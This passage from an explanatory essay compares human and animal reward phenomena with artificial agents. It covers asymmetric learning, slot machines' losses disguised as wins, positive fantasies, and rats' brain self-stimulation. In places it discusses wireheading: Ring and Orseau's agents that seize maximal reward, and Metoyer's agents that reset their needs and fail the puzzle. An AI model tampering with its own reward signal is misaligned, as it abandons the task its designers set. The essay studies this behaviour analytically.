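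The bias can be useful, possibly because it widens the gap between a learner's estimates, from 0.20 to 0.64 in the same calculation. With the wider gap, a learner that has found the better option is less likely to abandon it after a few failures. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (2024) cites research from the past decade in which the bias helped individuals make decisions, and finds that a moderate amount also helps groups.

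It is less certain that people learn this way. Someone who tends to repeat earlier choices can look like someone who discounts bad news, because both stay with an option after it fails. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (2021) reanalysed Palminteri and colleagues' data. In a model that didn't include repetition, the 20 people who saw only their chosen option's results had a significantly higher learning rate for good news than for bad (p = 0.03). Once the model included a gradually formed habit of repeating choices, the difference practically disappeared (p = 0.88). With only 20 people, this doesn't rule out a small bias, but much of the apparent bias may be habit.

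Expectations can also change the experience a person learns from. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* studied this with cues that carried no information about how intense a painful stimulus or mental task would be. A cue that suggests more pain can make the same stimulus hurt more. If people feel more pain because they expect it, and also learn more from experiences that match the cue, the false expectation can persist or even grow, whereas learning from the true intensity would eventually correct it. This feedback is closer to an agent that alters its own inputs, although the person doesn't do it deliberately.

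### Losses presented as wins

Slot machines can signal success when the player has lost money. Many let players bet on 20 or more lines at once. In an example from *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, a player bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations similar to those for a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

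According to *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, players tend to bet on as many lines as possible, and then get more disguised losses than real wins. Suppose 100 spins bring 10 real wins and 15 disguised losses. A player who counts both as wins thinks they won 25% of the time instead of 10%. The same paper describes an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which novices' skin conductance, a measure of arousal, was as high after disguised losses as after wins, and higher after both than after ordinary losses. Many later studies have found that at least some players mistake these losses for wins.

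The maker of the machine creates the misleading signal, so playing is more like practising in a simulator that reports too many wins than like wireheading. The player's balance is an outside check, but it only helps if players look at it and give it more weight than the celebration.

Changing the signal can help, even without changing the payouts. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, had people play a simulated slot machine that responded to disguised losses with either the usual positive sounds or negative ones. With negative sounds, players gave lower estimates of how often they had won, and their pauses after disguised losses were more like those after ordinary losses.

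A misleading signal may also keep people playing. The systematic review *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* reports that winning sounds and animations appear to strongly influence the urge to continue. It also reports that 10 of 11 studies linked near misses, which are losing results that look almost like wins, to large skin conductance responses. Players found near misses more motivating and more frustrating than ordinary losses. So a signal can encourage people to continue without convincing them that they have succeeded.

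### Imagined success and effort

People can also enjoy imagining a success that they know hasn't happened. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) ran four experiments to test whether this leaves people with less energy to pursue that success. They asked participants to imagine a desired future, then took physiological and behavioural measures of their energy. Participants with positive fantasies had less energy than those whose fantasies were negative or neutral or questioned the desired future.

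The comparison with a neutral group is the most informative, because a difference between positive fantasies and doubtful or negative ones could arise if the latter raised energy. The experiments support a causal effect on energy, but the evidence on achievement is weaker. In one experiment, students who had fantasised positively about the coming week felt less energised than a neutral group, and a week later they reported having accomplished less. That result depends on the students' own accounts. Earlier research had also found that people who spontaneously had positive fantasies went on to achieve less, but those people may have differed in other ways.

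This is the human result that most resembles Bach's passive superintelligence, but it does not require a false belief or a falsified reward. The rats, by contrast, ran mazes and crossed electrified grids for their stimulation. One difference is that the rats had to act to get each reward, while people can daydream without acting.

### What carries over to artificial agents

The learning rule carries over most directly, because the formula for updating an estimate is the same in a program. An artificial agent with learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1 would also settle at 0.75 on average. But standard algorithms usually use the same rate for good and bad news, so they don't have this bias unless someone builds it in or it arises another way. The experiments with rats and mice also confirm that a real learner can find a way to trigger its own reward signal directly and prefer it to the things that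 normally cause the signal. The animals learned this by trial and error, without the perfect planning of Ring and Orseau's agents, though the researchers had installed the lever and made it easy to find.

The same current can be more or less rewarding to an animal depending on its bodily state. At one strength of current, one of Olds's rats pressed three times as often when hungry as when full, but at other strengths hunger made no difference. A castrated rat with a different electrode position responded to a weak current when its testosterone was high, but when its testosterone was low it did not respond even to a current more than three times as strong. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) also found that going without food often greatly increased self-stimulation. This effect does not carry over to an agent that maximises a stored number,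 because a reward of 1 has the same value at every step unless the agent's designers decide otherwise.

Satiety is only a partial limit, even in animals. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a review from the University of Michigan, contrasts sites in the hypothalamus, where rats stopped only when physically exhausted, with sites where they usually reached a definite point of satiety. Tolerance does not seem to have limited them either. In daily one-hour sessions at high currents, Olds's rats usually pressed at the same rate for as many days or months as he tested them. An artificial agent doesn't need to sleep, so exhaustion would not interrupt it as it did the rats.

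Animals may also not want the strongest possible signal. Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows two rats that could use one lever to make the current slightly stronger and another to make it slightly weaker. In sessions of four and six hours, both rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent would have gone straight to the maximum. The reason for the difference may be that a stronger current spreads further, while raising a number in a computer's memory has no such side effect. Olds found that in parts of the hypothalamus, the stronger current reached areas where stimulation is unpleasant, and the rats pressed less.

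Giving an agent needs that build up and can be satisfied does not necessarily protect it from the loop. Metoyer's agents had three such needs, and nearly all the agents that could reset them with a single action failed to solve the puzzle.
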